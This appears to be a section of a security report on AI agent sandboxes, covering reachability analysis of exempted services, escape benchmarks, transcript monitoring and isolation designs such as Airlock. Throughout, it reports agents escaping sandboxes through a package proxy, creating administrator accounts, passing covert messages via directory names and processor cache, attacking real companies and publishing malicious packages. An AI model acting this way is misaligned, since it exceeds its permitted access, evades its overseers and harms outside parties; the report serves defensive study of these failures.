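Many company networks once had strong outer defenses but few inside, so anyone who got past the outer ones could move around freely. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020, describes an alternative in which designers assume that an attacker is already inside. A program isn't trusted just because it is on the company's network, and each request for access is decided separately.

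A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, using information such as who is asking, from what device and for what. A policy enforcement point then opens or closes the connection. NIST calls the area beyond the enforcement point an "implicit trust zone", where everyone is trusted because they passed the last check. NIST compares it to an airport, where passengers and staff who have been through security mix freely near the gates. Designers should make this zone as small as possible, because a checkpoint can't apply rules to what happens beyond it.

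A sandbox's network filter cannot stop a package proxy from reaching the internet, because the proxy opens its own connection, which doesn't pass through the filter. A zero-trust design would put another checkpoint between the proxy and the internet, because a request from the proxy could be harmful even though the company owns the proxy.

A checkpoint can use only the information it receives. With OpenAI's shared credential, even checking every request anew could not have distinguished agents by their login. The second checkpoint would have had the same problem, because it would have seen the proxy's identity, not the agent's.

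NIST acknowledges that organisations may not be able to apply every principle fully and expects most to combine zero trust with older perimeter defenses. To help them, a later NIST practice guide describes 19 example systems built with 24 collaborators from commercially available technology. Zero trust is therefore best understood as a direction for design. A product labelled "zero trust" may still have a large implicit trust zone, which an auditor has to find.

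### A worked example

Suppose a sandbox may contact only a package proxy, a log collector and a model API. The proxy may contact the internet to download packages. For simplicity, assume that the log collector and the model API lead nowhere else. The configuration then contains four permissions:

- sandbox → package proxy
- sandbox → log collector
- sandbox → model API
- package proxy → internet

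An auditor who looks for "sandbox → internet" won't find it and may report that the sandbox has no internet access. The report is correct about direct permissions.

To include indirect routes, the auditor computes the transitive closure of the permissions. Let R be the set of direct permissions, written as pairs (x, y), where x may contact y. The closure, R⁺, is the set of all pairs (x, z) for which a chain of one or more permissions in R leads from x to z. For example, if R contains (x, y) and (y, z), then R⁺ also contains (x, z).

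For one sandbox, the calculation is short:

1. Mark everything the sandbox may contact directly. This gives the proxy, the log collector and the model API.
2. Mark everything those services may contact. The proxy adds the internet.
3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new. Here the next pass adds nothing, so the calculation ends.

The closure therefore contains (sandbox, internet), although the list of permissions does not. If the operator deletes "package proxy → internet", the first pass marks the same three services and the second adds nothing, so the result no longer includes the internet.

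| Destination | Direct permission from the sandbox | Reachable by some route | Reachable after the proxy loses its own connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log collector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model API | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | No |

The operator has not changed the sandbox's own permissions. The agent can still install packages the proxy already holds, but someone must now supply new ones another way.

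The last column also depends on the assumption about the other two services. If the model API stores files for anyone with an account, as Anthropic's did, the auditor should add the arrow "model API → internet", because the sandbox can then reach the internet even with the proxy offline. A log collector that forwards its records to an outside company needs a similar arrow.

### How to read an indirect route

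A pair in the closure is a usable route only if every program along it forwards what it receives. For example, a proxy that downloads named packages from one registry gives an agent much less access than an open connection would. On a large network, most machines can reach the internet through some chain of services, so an auditor who reported every such chain as a fault would produce a list too long to be useful.

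Lampson's transitivity rule suggests a better use for the result. The auditor can list each unconfined program in the middle of a chain as one the operator trusts, knowingly or not.

The closest rule in SP 800-53 is CA-3(7), which covers "transitive (downstream)" exchanges of information. An organisation must identify the further systems that its partners' systems exchange information with. If it cannot verify or validate the controls on those systems, it must make sure the exchanges stop. NIST considers it necessary to identify these exchanges for systems that are essential to an organisation's mission, including its most valuable ones.

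CA-3(7) is hard to apply to coding agents because an operator can inspect its own package proxy but can seldom check the systems behind a public registry or code host. Applied literally, the rule would remove many of the approved sites that agents use every day. It is more practical for a high-risk test, where the operator can list the services in advance and run most of them itself.

Tracing the exemptions at OpenAI would have led to the internet from the start, even without knowledge of the flaws in Artifactory. But the route was deliberate, so the harder question was whether the proxy could withstand the agents that used it. After the incident, OpenAI wrote that blocking direct access had not been enough when workloads could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led elsewhere. It now prohibits high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive Internet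 access", but they may still use a service that holds cached internet content. An auditor would next check what that service can contact.

### Tools that compute network routes

A real network may have thousands of machines, with permissions spread across firewall rules, routing tables and links between private networks. Cloud companies offer tools that read these settings and calculate which machines can reach which. Amazon's Reachability Analyzer, for instance, uses the configuration to work out whether traffic could pass from a given source to a given destination, without sending any. It then either lists the steps in the route or identifies what blocks the traffic. A companion tool, Network Access Analyzer, searches for all routes of a kind the operator describes, such as those from a group of machines to the internet.

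These tools can find a route that nobody has used yet, and they are good at finding openings left by mistake. They might have caught the open connection at Irregular, though that depends on which setting was wrong.

They are less helpful with proxies, because they generally follow network traffic and not the requests that programs make for one another. In the worked example, such a tool could find one route from the sandbox to the proxy and another from the proxy to the internet, yet correctly report that no network traffic passes from the sandbox to the internet. An auditor who knows that the proxy makes requests on behalf of its users has to join the two routes. The auditor has to do the same for tool servers, build systems and code editors.

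### Official guidance for agents

Official guidance specifically for agents is recent. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cyber security agency, announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), warns that incomplete or outdated allowlists may let agents use resources or commands beyond their intended privileges. It also warns against checking permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit an "allow" decision long after the reason for it has gone.

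One of its invented scenarios shows how such trust builds up. A company gives an agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the first agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

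The agencies recommend that operators keep a registry of their agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in it. Operators should also register components from other companies and restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools, which someone should check regularly. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete records.

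Comparing a registry with the running system is more useful than reviewing the registry alone, because it can reveal agents or accounts that nobody recorded. Responders at OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on the package proxy. Comparing the server's accounts with an approved list could have exposed them earlier.

The guidance has no direct equivalent of CA-3(7) and no explicit instruction for operators to trace what their approved services can reach. Its nearest substitute is a recommendation to analyse the whole system, because many risks come from interactions between components that look safe separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with MIT. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then draw who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback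 each controller receives. They then look for situations in which a command, or the lack of one, would lead to a loss.

An STPA diagram includes people as well as machines. OpenAI's staff decided on June 27 to let the run continue. An STPA diagram would show who received the alert, what they knew and whether they could stop the run, while a network map would omit the decision. STPA takes far more work than computing a closure, and its results depend on how well the analysts understand the system.

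The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Hacking evaluations don't fit that description, and neither do many of the coding jobs companies already give to agents.

NIST has proposed more detailed rules, called overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of controls already adapted to a particular kind of system. The proposed overlays include one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. They could specify details that SP 800-53 leaves to each organisation, such as how often to review an allowlist. Australia's government has also published criteria for its departments. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* warns that weak controls over tools and the protocols agents use to interact make injection attacks more likely.

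### What the maps miss

Undocumented features are the most obvious gap, because an auditor can draw only the connections that someone has configured or described. Few auditors would have drawn an arrow for the certificate check that opened a way out of Vercel's sandbox. Auditors could instead assume that any server they can't inspect may contact anything, which is safer but means treating nearly every approved site as equivalent to the open internet.

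Shared stores are easy to miss even when every connection is on the map. Suppose sandboxes A and B use the same package proxy. The permissions are "A → proxy" and "B → proxy". Following these arrows never leads from A to B, because they show only who may open a connection. The arrows on a data-flow diagram show which way data moves, so the diagram has a route from A to B if A can write to the proxy and B can read from it. OpenAI's agents used this kind of route for their message board.

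The diagram will still be wrong if its author believes agents can't write to the proxy. Few people would think of directory names as a place to store data, but agents used them for messages after the July rebuild. SP 800-53 is only partly helpful. SC-4 requires organisations to prevent unauthorised transfers through shared resources, but NIST explains that it concerns information left behind by earlier users. It excludes covert channels, where someone manipulates a shared resource to get around restrictions on information. The directory names fit that category fairly well, so an auditor could have approved the proxy under SC-4. A separate design principle, "minimized sharing", would have addressed the problem more directly, since it allows components to share a resource only if this is absolutely necessary.

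Borrowed credentials change what a program can do without changing any network setting. An auditor can add the known ones to the map. For example, if a machine stores a key to a database, the map should have an arrow from the machine to the database. But according to OpenAI, from July 9 to July 13 agents also used an exposed credential to store files in an account belonging to another company's customer. A map of OpenAI's own network could not have included that account.

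Finally, a correct map can become wrong soon after the audit. OpenAI writes that security gaps often come from human error or from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks". If a supplier moves a tool server to a different host but keeps its name, the route on the auditor's map will lead to a different machine. Agents can also add routes, as they did when they took over a test application and used it as a relay. OpenAI has since added controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. It also concluded that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, and recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continually try to break it.

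## Testing the exemptions and searching past runs

A map of permissions shows only what an agent should be able to reach, so someone also has to test the boundary, or read the records of agents that have already tested it, to learn what the agent can reach in practice. Companies did some of both before the summer of 2026. OpenAI had tested the sandbox its agents later escaped, and Anthropic had been using its models to probe its sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview. But Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran for it.

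### Checks before a run

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices that Anthropic also adopted. By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this configuration before every evaluation, not just when they build the environment.

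Environments change between runs, so one check isn't enough. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so an invented company name that was unused when someone wrote the scenario may later belong to a real business. It wants to recheck both names and settings before each run.

A basic connection check takes little effort. A program in the sandbox tries to contact outside addresses, and the sandbox passes if every attempt fails. This check would probably have caught the open connection in Opus 4.7's container at Irregular. The research model's route ran through the machines it was supposed to attack, so the evaluator would have had to repeat the check from those machines to find it.

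Such a check is much worse at finding exemptions. OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed, because they had no direct connection to the internet. Even the rebuilt package proxy might have passed a test on July 6, two days before agents got through it.

Anthropic's practices therefore also require evaluators to let the model look for a way out of the sandbox. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the environment has no internet access. Ideally, the exercise takes place inside a second sandbox, which would contain the model if it escaped the first.

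Cutting off the internet makes the exercise safer but less informative about exempted services. If testers disconnect a package proxy from the internet, they may see the model take control of it, but they can't see whether the model could then have used it to get online. To find out, they would need to put a simulated internet behind the proxy. Anthropic's default sandbox has no package proxy, so it doesn't have this problem.

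### How much a failed escape proves

Anthropic wants evaluators to test at length, because an evaluation may consist of thousands of runs. Suppose a model finds a way out in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n failures, testers can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 3/n.

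If a hundred escape attempts all fail, the escape rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 30 escapes in a thousand runs. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000, the upper limit that Irregular gives for its own incidents, would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Fewer may be enough, because a model told to escape will usually try harder than one solving a puzzle. But OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, and testing one agent at a time would not reproduce that.

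Evaluators should also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, since agents often look outside the permitted area when they get stuck. ExploitGym had 198 unsolved tasks, which made it an obvious candidate for this check. The check would have been less useful in two of the incidents at Irregular, where the target was available at first and disappeared during the run.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase network limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and gives the model reason to think that whatever it finds online is simulated.

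### SandboxEscapeBench

The most systematic public test of escape ability is SandboxEscapeBench, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a nested sandbox, in which the agent works in a container inside a virtual machine. A file containing a flag is in the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that retrieves the flag has escaped the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the researchers' own systems.

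The researchers planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. The agent is told to escape but not which weakness to use. The researchers also wrote a working solution for every task, which shows that each can be solved. An expert rated the difficulty by estimating how long a security professional with experience of container escapes would need, and two others checked the ratings.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Kind of weakness | Estimated time for a professional | Early results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
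|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Obvious misconfiguration | Under 10 minutes | High success rates |
| 2 | 3 | Well-known technique | 10–30 minutes | High success rates |
| 3 | 7 | Needs specific knowledge or several steps | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% each |
| 4 | 2 | Complex known flaw | 30 minutes to 1 hour | None |
| 5 | 3 | Kernel or advanced runtime flaw | 1–2 hours | None |

Across all tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku in 18%. Many runs cost about a dollar. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which summarises these early results, reports that every successful escape used a previously disclosed vulnerability.

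The results were soon out of date. In an update, Marchand and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. They contrast this with Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The newer models could use 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, and success had already been rising with the token budget. Solving a task at least once in five attempts is also easier than solving it every time. Mythos Preview failed 14 runs, so if it made the usual five attempts at each task, about 84% of its attempts succeeded, still far more than for Opus 4.5. In all 14 failed runs, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's attack had crashed it.

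Low scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, well below the older GPT-5. The researchers suspect a change in training, but GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures. When a model gives up early, its failure shows little about how strong a sandbox is. The researchers also warn that a lack of successes at one budget does not rule out a vulnerability.

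The benchmark is of limited use for exempted channels because it mostly tests the container's isolation. A few tasks involve trusted programs on the host. In one, the agent can send commands to Docker's background service, as in one of Pillar Security's cases. In another, a scheduled job on the host copies files out of the container. But the agents start with internet access, so no task measures whether they could get online through a package proxy. The researchers also left out flaws in applications, because those depend on which applications an operator has installed. Artifactory's flaws were of that kind. An agent that sent files to a stranger through an approved website, without trying to reach the host, would score zero.

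The benchmark measures how likely a given model is to exploit a weakness that is present, so operators also can't use it to check whether their own sandboxes contain any of these weaknesses. Designers can easily leave openings by accident. During the benchmark's development, models found four unintended ways to the flag, two of which used default logins left on the virtual machine. The researchers found these shortcuts by reading transcripts of successful escapes, and then closed them.

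### Simulating a trusted package server

Anthropic has built a test that includes a trusted service, based on the Hugging Face incident. A model gets a hacking task that it can't complete honestly. It can reach the flag only by going through a simulated internal package manager and then attacking a simulated Hugging Face. The model may also find a message board where other agents have left instructions. Anthropic made the flaws easy to exploit in order to measure the model's willingness to exploit them rather than its skill.

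None of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. In a related test, the solution to a hacking task was outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

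These tests check the agent, not the boundary, so they can show that a model is likely to misuse a package server given the chance, but not whether a particular server would let it. The percentages are also rough. An automated auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, which raises the rates. And whenever the models did serious harm, they had reasoned that the systems or people involved were fake, which was correct because these were simulations. Anthropic has made the scenarios a standard part of its testing before release, including an impossible task, a kind of test it had never tried before the incidents.

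### Tests that keep running

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. The tools are meant to look for flaws in supporting services and configuration as well as in individual programs. This breadth matters for exemptions because a package server can pass its own tests and still provide a way out of a sandbox. When OpenAI described the plan in August, its existing security teams were doing the first assessments, and it was still working towards continuous testing by agents.

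OpenAI is also adding automated probers and tripwires. A prober regularly tests a control, for example by attempting a connection that the firewall should block. It can detect a changed setting the same day, whereas a check before the next evaluation might come weeks later. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password, that sets off an alarm when anyone uses it. No legitimate task needs the decoy, so false alarms should be rare.

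Neither probers nor decoys are well suited to catching misuse of ordinary permissions. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with a valid credential and normal write access. A prober that tested forbidden connections would have found no problem, and the agents might never have touched a decoy. OpenAI has published no figures on how well either method works.

Outsiders can test the monitoring too. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's later review of OpenAI's monitoring also found several. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report, Anthropic had fixed only some of the vulnerabilities in its systems by August. In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged that there were simple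 ways to disable the monitoring but withheld the details.

### Searching old transcripts

Reviews after a run can find behavior that nobody thought to test for. But a large developer has too many transcripts for people to read, so it narrows them down in stages, each covering only the runs that the previous stage selected. Staff choose which runs to search, a filter that takes little compute picks out suspicious ones, an AI model reads those, and people check what the model flags.

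Anthropic began its first review on a Thursday in July. Staff stopped all hacking evaluations that day, and by Friday they had found three incidents among 141,006 runs.

To work at that speed, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search for relevant material, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been online, including the January incident. The error was in choosing what to review. This is difficult when the aim is to find tests that were online by mistake, because a list of tests that were supposed to have internet access would not include them.

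The later search was much broader, covering about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The filter passed just under 2% of them to Claude to read.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it searched its transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that the search was needed to find them. The search added evidence that there were no others as serious. It also found the four again, which is a useful check on the method. But all four involved the public internet, so finding them again is little evidence of how well the method would detect agents misusing an internal package server.

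OpenAI tried a search better suited to that problem, checking agents' reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face attack for signs of unauthorised communication. Some agents had written notes into shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test the system, and others had found the notes and realised that other agents were present. The overall rate of such communication stayed fairly constant during training, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. This kind of search doesn't rely on internet addresses, but it can miss communication that agents don't disclose in their reasoning.

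Reviews can also find openings before they do harm. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach something outside.

All this reading takes a lot of work. Semafor reports that many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the outside investigation at OpenAI contained millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens each, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them. The Next Web argues that almost no other developer could carry out a search on Anthropic's scale, though a smaller developer would also have fewer transcripts to search.

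### Why reviewers dismiss true alarms

In 2026, Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments. This mistake is easy to make when real problems are rare, though carelessness may also have contributed. Suppose 10 runs in 100,000 contain a real incident, and a monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. Reviewers then get about 2,010 alarms, of which only about one in 200 is real, so someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time.

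Hacking evaluations are harder to monitor because the permitted work looks like an attack. Irregular says existing monitors flag most of what models are supposed to do in its tests. The harmful actions also tended to come late, often after hundreds of steps, so a reviewer who reads only the beginning of a flagged run will probably miss them.

One way to choose a monitor is to run it on transcripts of known incidents. Anthropic did this with three of its own cases:

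| Incident | Filters on its public models | Claude Code's automatic approval check | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
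| Research model breaks into an unrelated company | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Flagged it, but probably only because the model stated the harm |

The filters look best because they would have stopped every run near the start, but the trigger would probably have been the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. They would also stop a run in which nothing went wrong, so they are no use for monitoring these tests. Anthropic says the new live classifier it built after the incidents reliably catches this behavior. That is encouraging, but a classifier designed with these incidents in mind should do well on them.

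Adding a stage that removes false alarms makes the workload manageable. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a system whose second stage leaves about 50 transcripts a week for researchers to read. They can read that many carefully, but they will never see a real incident that the earlier stages discarded. At the time, the monitor covered roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agents, though the company has since extended its coverage.

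### What each method catches

| Method | When | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection check | Before each run | Connections left open by mistake | Routes through permitted services | Little, once automated |
| Supervised escape attempts | Before a series of runs | Flaws in the sandbox and any services included | Rare escapes, and those that need many agents | Staff time and many model runs |
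| SandboxEscapeBench | When choosing a sandbox for a model | Ability to exploit known container weaknesses | Package proxies and approved websites | About a dollar for many early runs |
| Simulated incidents | Before a model's release | Willingness to misuse a trusted service | Whether a real service can be misused | Building a convincing simulation |
| Probers and tripwires | Continuously | Changed settings, and agents that touch a decoy | Misuse of ordinary permissions | Setting up and maintaining them |
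| Transcript review | After a run | Behavior nobody predicted | Runs outside the search, and signs the filter ignores | Computing and staff time, after any harm |

The method that takes the least effort would probably have prevented most of the incidents at Irregular, since the connection was open. At OpenAI, supervised attempts would have had to include the package proxy and find its unknown flaws, which the agents needed weeks and a shared message board to do. Transcripts had recorded the misuse since the spring, so OpenAI could have discovered it by reviewing them in May, well before the attack.

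Nearly all of these methods fail to cover approved websites, because an agent can leak files through those sites without escaping containment. Researchers exposed this problem in Cowork and NemoClaw by planting malicious instructions and checking whether private data got out.

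## Designs that narrow or remove exemptions

An operator who finds a risky exemption can remove it or limit what an agent would gain by misusing it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did both. On July 20, 2026, it stopped the research containers from contacting Artifactory, and it later removed the package proxy from that environment. It also deleted the private links between the containers and WebCache, denied all outbound network access at first, and required every workload there to run in a small virtual machine. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, as a result of a company-wide security effort it had begun in April.

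### Stored copies in place of live services

A package server can supply packages without an internet connection. An operator can choose the packages in advance, download them on another machine, and copy them to the server. Agents then install from it as usual. An agent that takes over the server still has no route to the internet.

Agents must also have no way to write to the copy. An offline server that accepted uploads would have closed the route to the internet in OpenAI's case, but agents could still have used it as a message board. The operator still has to trust the people who wrote the packages, the person who chose them, and the machine that brings in updates, which needs an internet connection. Provenance records can confirm where a package came from, but not that it is safe.

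OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, a blog post from a company that sells software for running coding agents, recommends such a private registry along with local imitations of outside services. It argues that if the registry is compromised, the agent fails "but it does not escape." This is true only if the registry cannot fetch anything itself. One of the two products the post suggests is Artifactory, which OpenAI was also running inside its own network. Its safety depends on whether the server downloads missing packages on request, which the post doesn't spell out. The post acknowledges that keeping the registry and the imitations up to date takes real work.

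OpenAI has since applied the same idea to the web. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an "offline world" for its models. The company saved and indexed a large number of real web pages, and models practise searching and browsing on those, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. OpenAI now uses this setup for all reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on its frontier models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the change to the year's series of incidents. The August plan still let some research workloads fetch live pages if OpenAI approved them case by case.

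A stored web is less realistic than a live one, because its pages don't change and outside services don't respond. A task could also become impossible because nobody saved a page it depends on. In May, an impossible spreadsheet task led an agent to attack the proxy.

### Separate credentials, and keys outside the sandbox

OpenAI's shared credential made thousands of agents look like one user. If each agent has its own credential, the server can give it private storage, record what it did, and cancel its access without affecting the others. This works only if the server refuses requests without a credential, which OpenAI's rebuilt package proxy did not always do.

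Even with separate credentials, the operator must still trust the server's login code. The agents that made themselves administrators in June could have done so with their own credentials, although the server's records might then have shown which run was responsible.

Anthropic took similar measures in its spring effort. It now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. It also cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and retired some shared internal services.

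Keeping keys outside the sandbox, as Vercel and Cloudflare do, goes further because the agent never holds the real key. If the key permits only one operation, it also resembles Hardy's capabilities. The operator must still trust the program that holds the keys, and that program can send a key to the wrong place, as Docker's flaw showed. The design also doesn't stop agents from using keys they find elsewhere, such as the exposed ones they used against Hugging Face.

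### Virtual machines in place of containers

A container shares a kernel with its host, so one kernel flaw may be enough to let an agent out. A virtual machine adds another barrier, a program called a hypervisor, between the agent and the physical server. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's design for Linux runs a restricted container, which limits the files and processes the agent can touch, inside a lightweight virtual machine. An agent that breaks out of the container controls only that virtual machine. Firewalls around the physical server limit its connections.

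The operator still trusts the hypervisor, the imitation hardware it presents to the virtual machine, and the host's kernel. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports a test of these parts. A researcher at the security company told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to escape from the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally used as a sandbox. The model worked on its own for hours and escaped in three successive versions of the test:

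- With the computer as it was, it used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel.
- After a full update, it used publicly known flaws whose fixes had not reached the packaged software, or that nobody had classified as security problems.
- After the researcher rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code, it found several flaws that nobody had reported.

Prompt updates would therefore have stopped only the first escape. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's conclusion about ready-made virtual machines: "There is simply too much attack surface." Even giving one a display added parts that an agent could attack.

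This was one general-purpose setup on a developer's computer. Lightweight virtual machines usually leave out much of the emulated hardware, so they should be harder to escape, but escape is still possible. OpenAI lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings from using its strongest models to attack its new environment.

Virtual machines on one server also share its physical hardware. In another of OpenAI's tests, two agents had separate virtual machines, no network and no common file that both could write to, but they exchanged messages through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both machines used. Lampson would have called this a covert channel. In most of the tests, OpenAI had given the agents hints about the direction to try or how to encode the messages, so the result shows that the channel exists but is weak evidence of how often agents would find it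 unaided. Huxiu reports that some readers approved of giving the attackers favorable conditions, while others complained that the agents had been given all the tools. The first group has the better argument if the purpose is to find openings, since an attacker can easily be given a hint once another agent has discovered the method. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems and now monitors for such communication.

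Strengthening a sandbox does not close the channels exempted from it. Agents at OpenAI reached the internet through the package proxy on July 8, a day before any agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox.

### When two barriers fail together

OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network control around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI says that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. How much the second layer helps depends on whether the two layers fail for different reasons.

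Suppose each barrier has a 1% chance of failing during a long series of tests. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 0.01%, which is one series in 10,000.

Now suppose each barrier still fails 1% of the time overall, but there is a 0.5% chance of a fault that opens both at once. The chance that both fail is then at least 0.5%, or 50 series in 10,000, which is fifty times what it would be if the barriers failed independently. The exact figure is slightly higher because the barriers can also fail separately in the same series. If q is each barrier's chance of failing when the shared fault is absent, then 0.005 + 0.995q = 0.01, so q is about 0.005. The chance of a joint failure is 0.005 + 0.995q², or about 0.5025%.

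Adding a third barrier doesn't help if the same fault opens it too. Three independent barriers would all fail in one series in a million, but with the shared fault the rate stays at about 0.5%, however many barriers the operator adds.

Two firewalls can easily share a fault. They may take their rules from the same configuration tool or accept the same administrator's password. They may also allow the same service, in which case a flaw in that service, like those in Artifactory, can be used to get past both.

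The 1% is better understood as the chance that a barrier contains a flaw the agents can find, rather than the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because agents keep trying and can reuse any flaw they find. A model that can find one kind of flaw may well be able to find the other, which makes the failures less independent. Agents that share a message board can also get past one barrier, leave notes, and let others work on the next. OpenAI's statement that agents facing several independent controls would have to get past all of them "simultaneously" therefore overstates the difficulty for these agents.

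Anthropic's default block on outbound traffic is a useful second barrier because it does not rely on the settings of any one sandbox. But it covers only Anthropic's clusters, so it could not have prevented the incidents at Irregular, whose network was outside them.

### Airlock: a second machine between the agent and everything else

*Airlock*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a more drastic separation. Each agent gets its own virtual machine, and a second virtual machine handles all of the agent's network and storage traffic. Both are "confidential" virtual machines, which means the processor and its firmware stop even the host's operating system from reading their private memory.

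The threat model is unusually harsh. The researchers assume that the agent has escaped its sandbox and controls everything in its own virtual machine, including the kernel. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be malicious and may help the agent. The design works in five steps:

1. The user writes one policy listing the network destinations the agent may contact and another listing the files it may read or change. The user also supplies any keys the agent will need. The keys stay in the second machine, which is called the Airlock machine.
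2. The firmware checks that the two machines have named each other as partners. It creates a region of memory that only they can use, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.
3. The agent starts work in a machine with no usable network card or disk of its own. Each network or file request passes through the shared memory to the Airlock machine.
4. Software in the Airlock machine checks the request against the policy. For an approved connection, it contacts the destination itself and replaces the agent's fake key with the real one. It checks file requests from every program in the agent's machine, not just from the agent.
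5. A logging program links its records with hashes and sends them to an append-only ledger outside the computer. The agent's new encrypted web connections open only after the outside ledger has accepted a record of them.

If an agent later took over the Airlock machine as well, it could ignore the policies and use the keys, but it could not rewrite records already in the outside ledger. At most, the last few seconds of records about file accesses, name lookups and unencrypted web requests would be missing. The logging program writes an entry every ten seconds even when nothing is happening, so a reader can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

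No processor with the necessary Arm technology was on sale when the researchers ran their tests, so they measured speed on a small board that imitates it in software. They gave an agent 12 tasks and ran each six times, with and without Airlock.

| Measurement | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Average time per task | 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7 (7% more) |
| Part of that time spent on local work | 20.7 seconds instead of 15.5 (33% more) |
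| Average time per task with the logging program on | 95.0 seconds |
| Most file operations | Up to 14% slower |
| Writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% lower throughput, and 2.5 times the delay |
| Data rate between the agent and the program that checks its connections | 51–70% lower |

The agent's user would notice little of the extra local work, because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the language model. The log added about a quarter of a second to each new connection, and a task opened about 15. These figures are rough because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and the researchers expect real hardware to be faster. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

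Airlock still relies on the processor, its firmware, and everything in the Airlock machine, which includes a full Linux kernel. Airlock adds 629 lines to the firmware. The programs in the Airlock machine must correctly handle whatever the agent sends them, which the paper assumes they do. An agent working with a malicious host might still pass information through timing or shared hardware.

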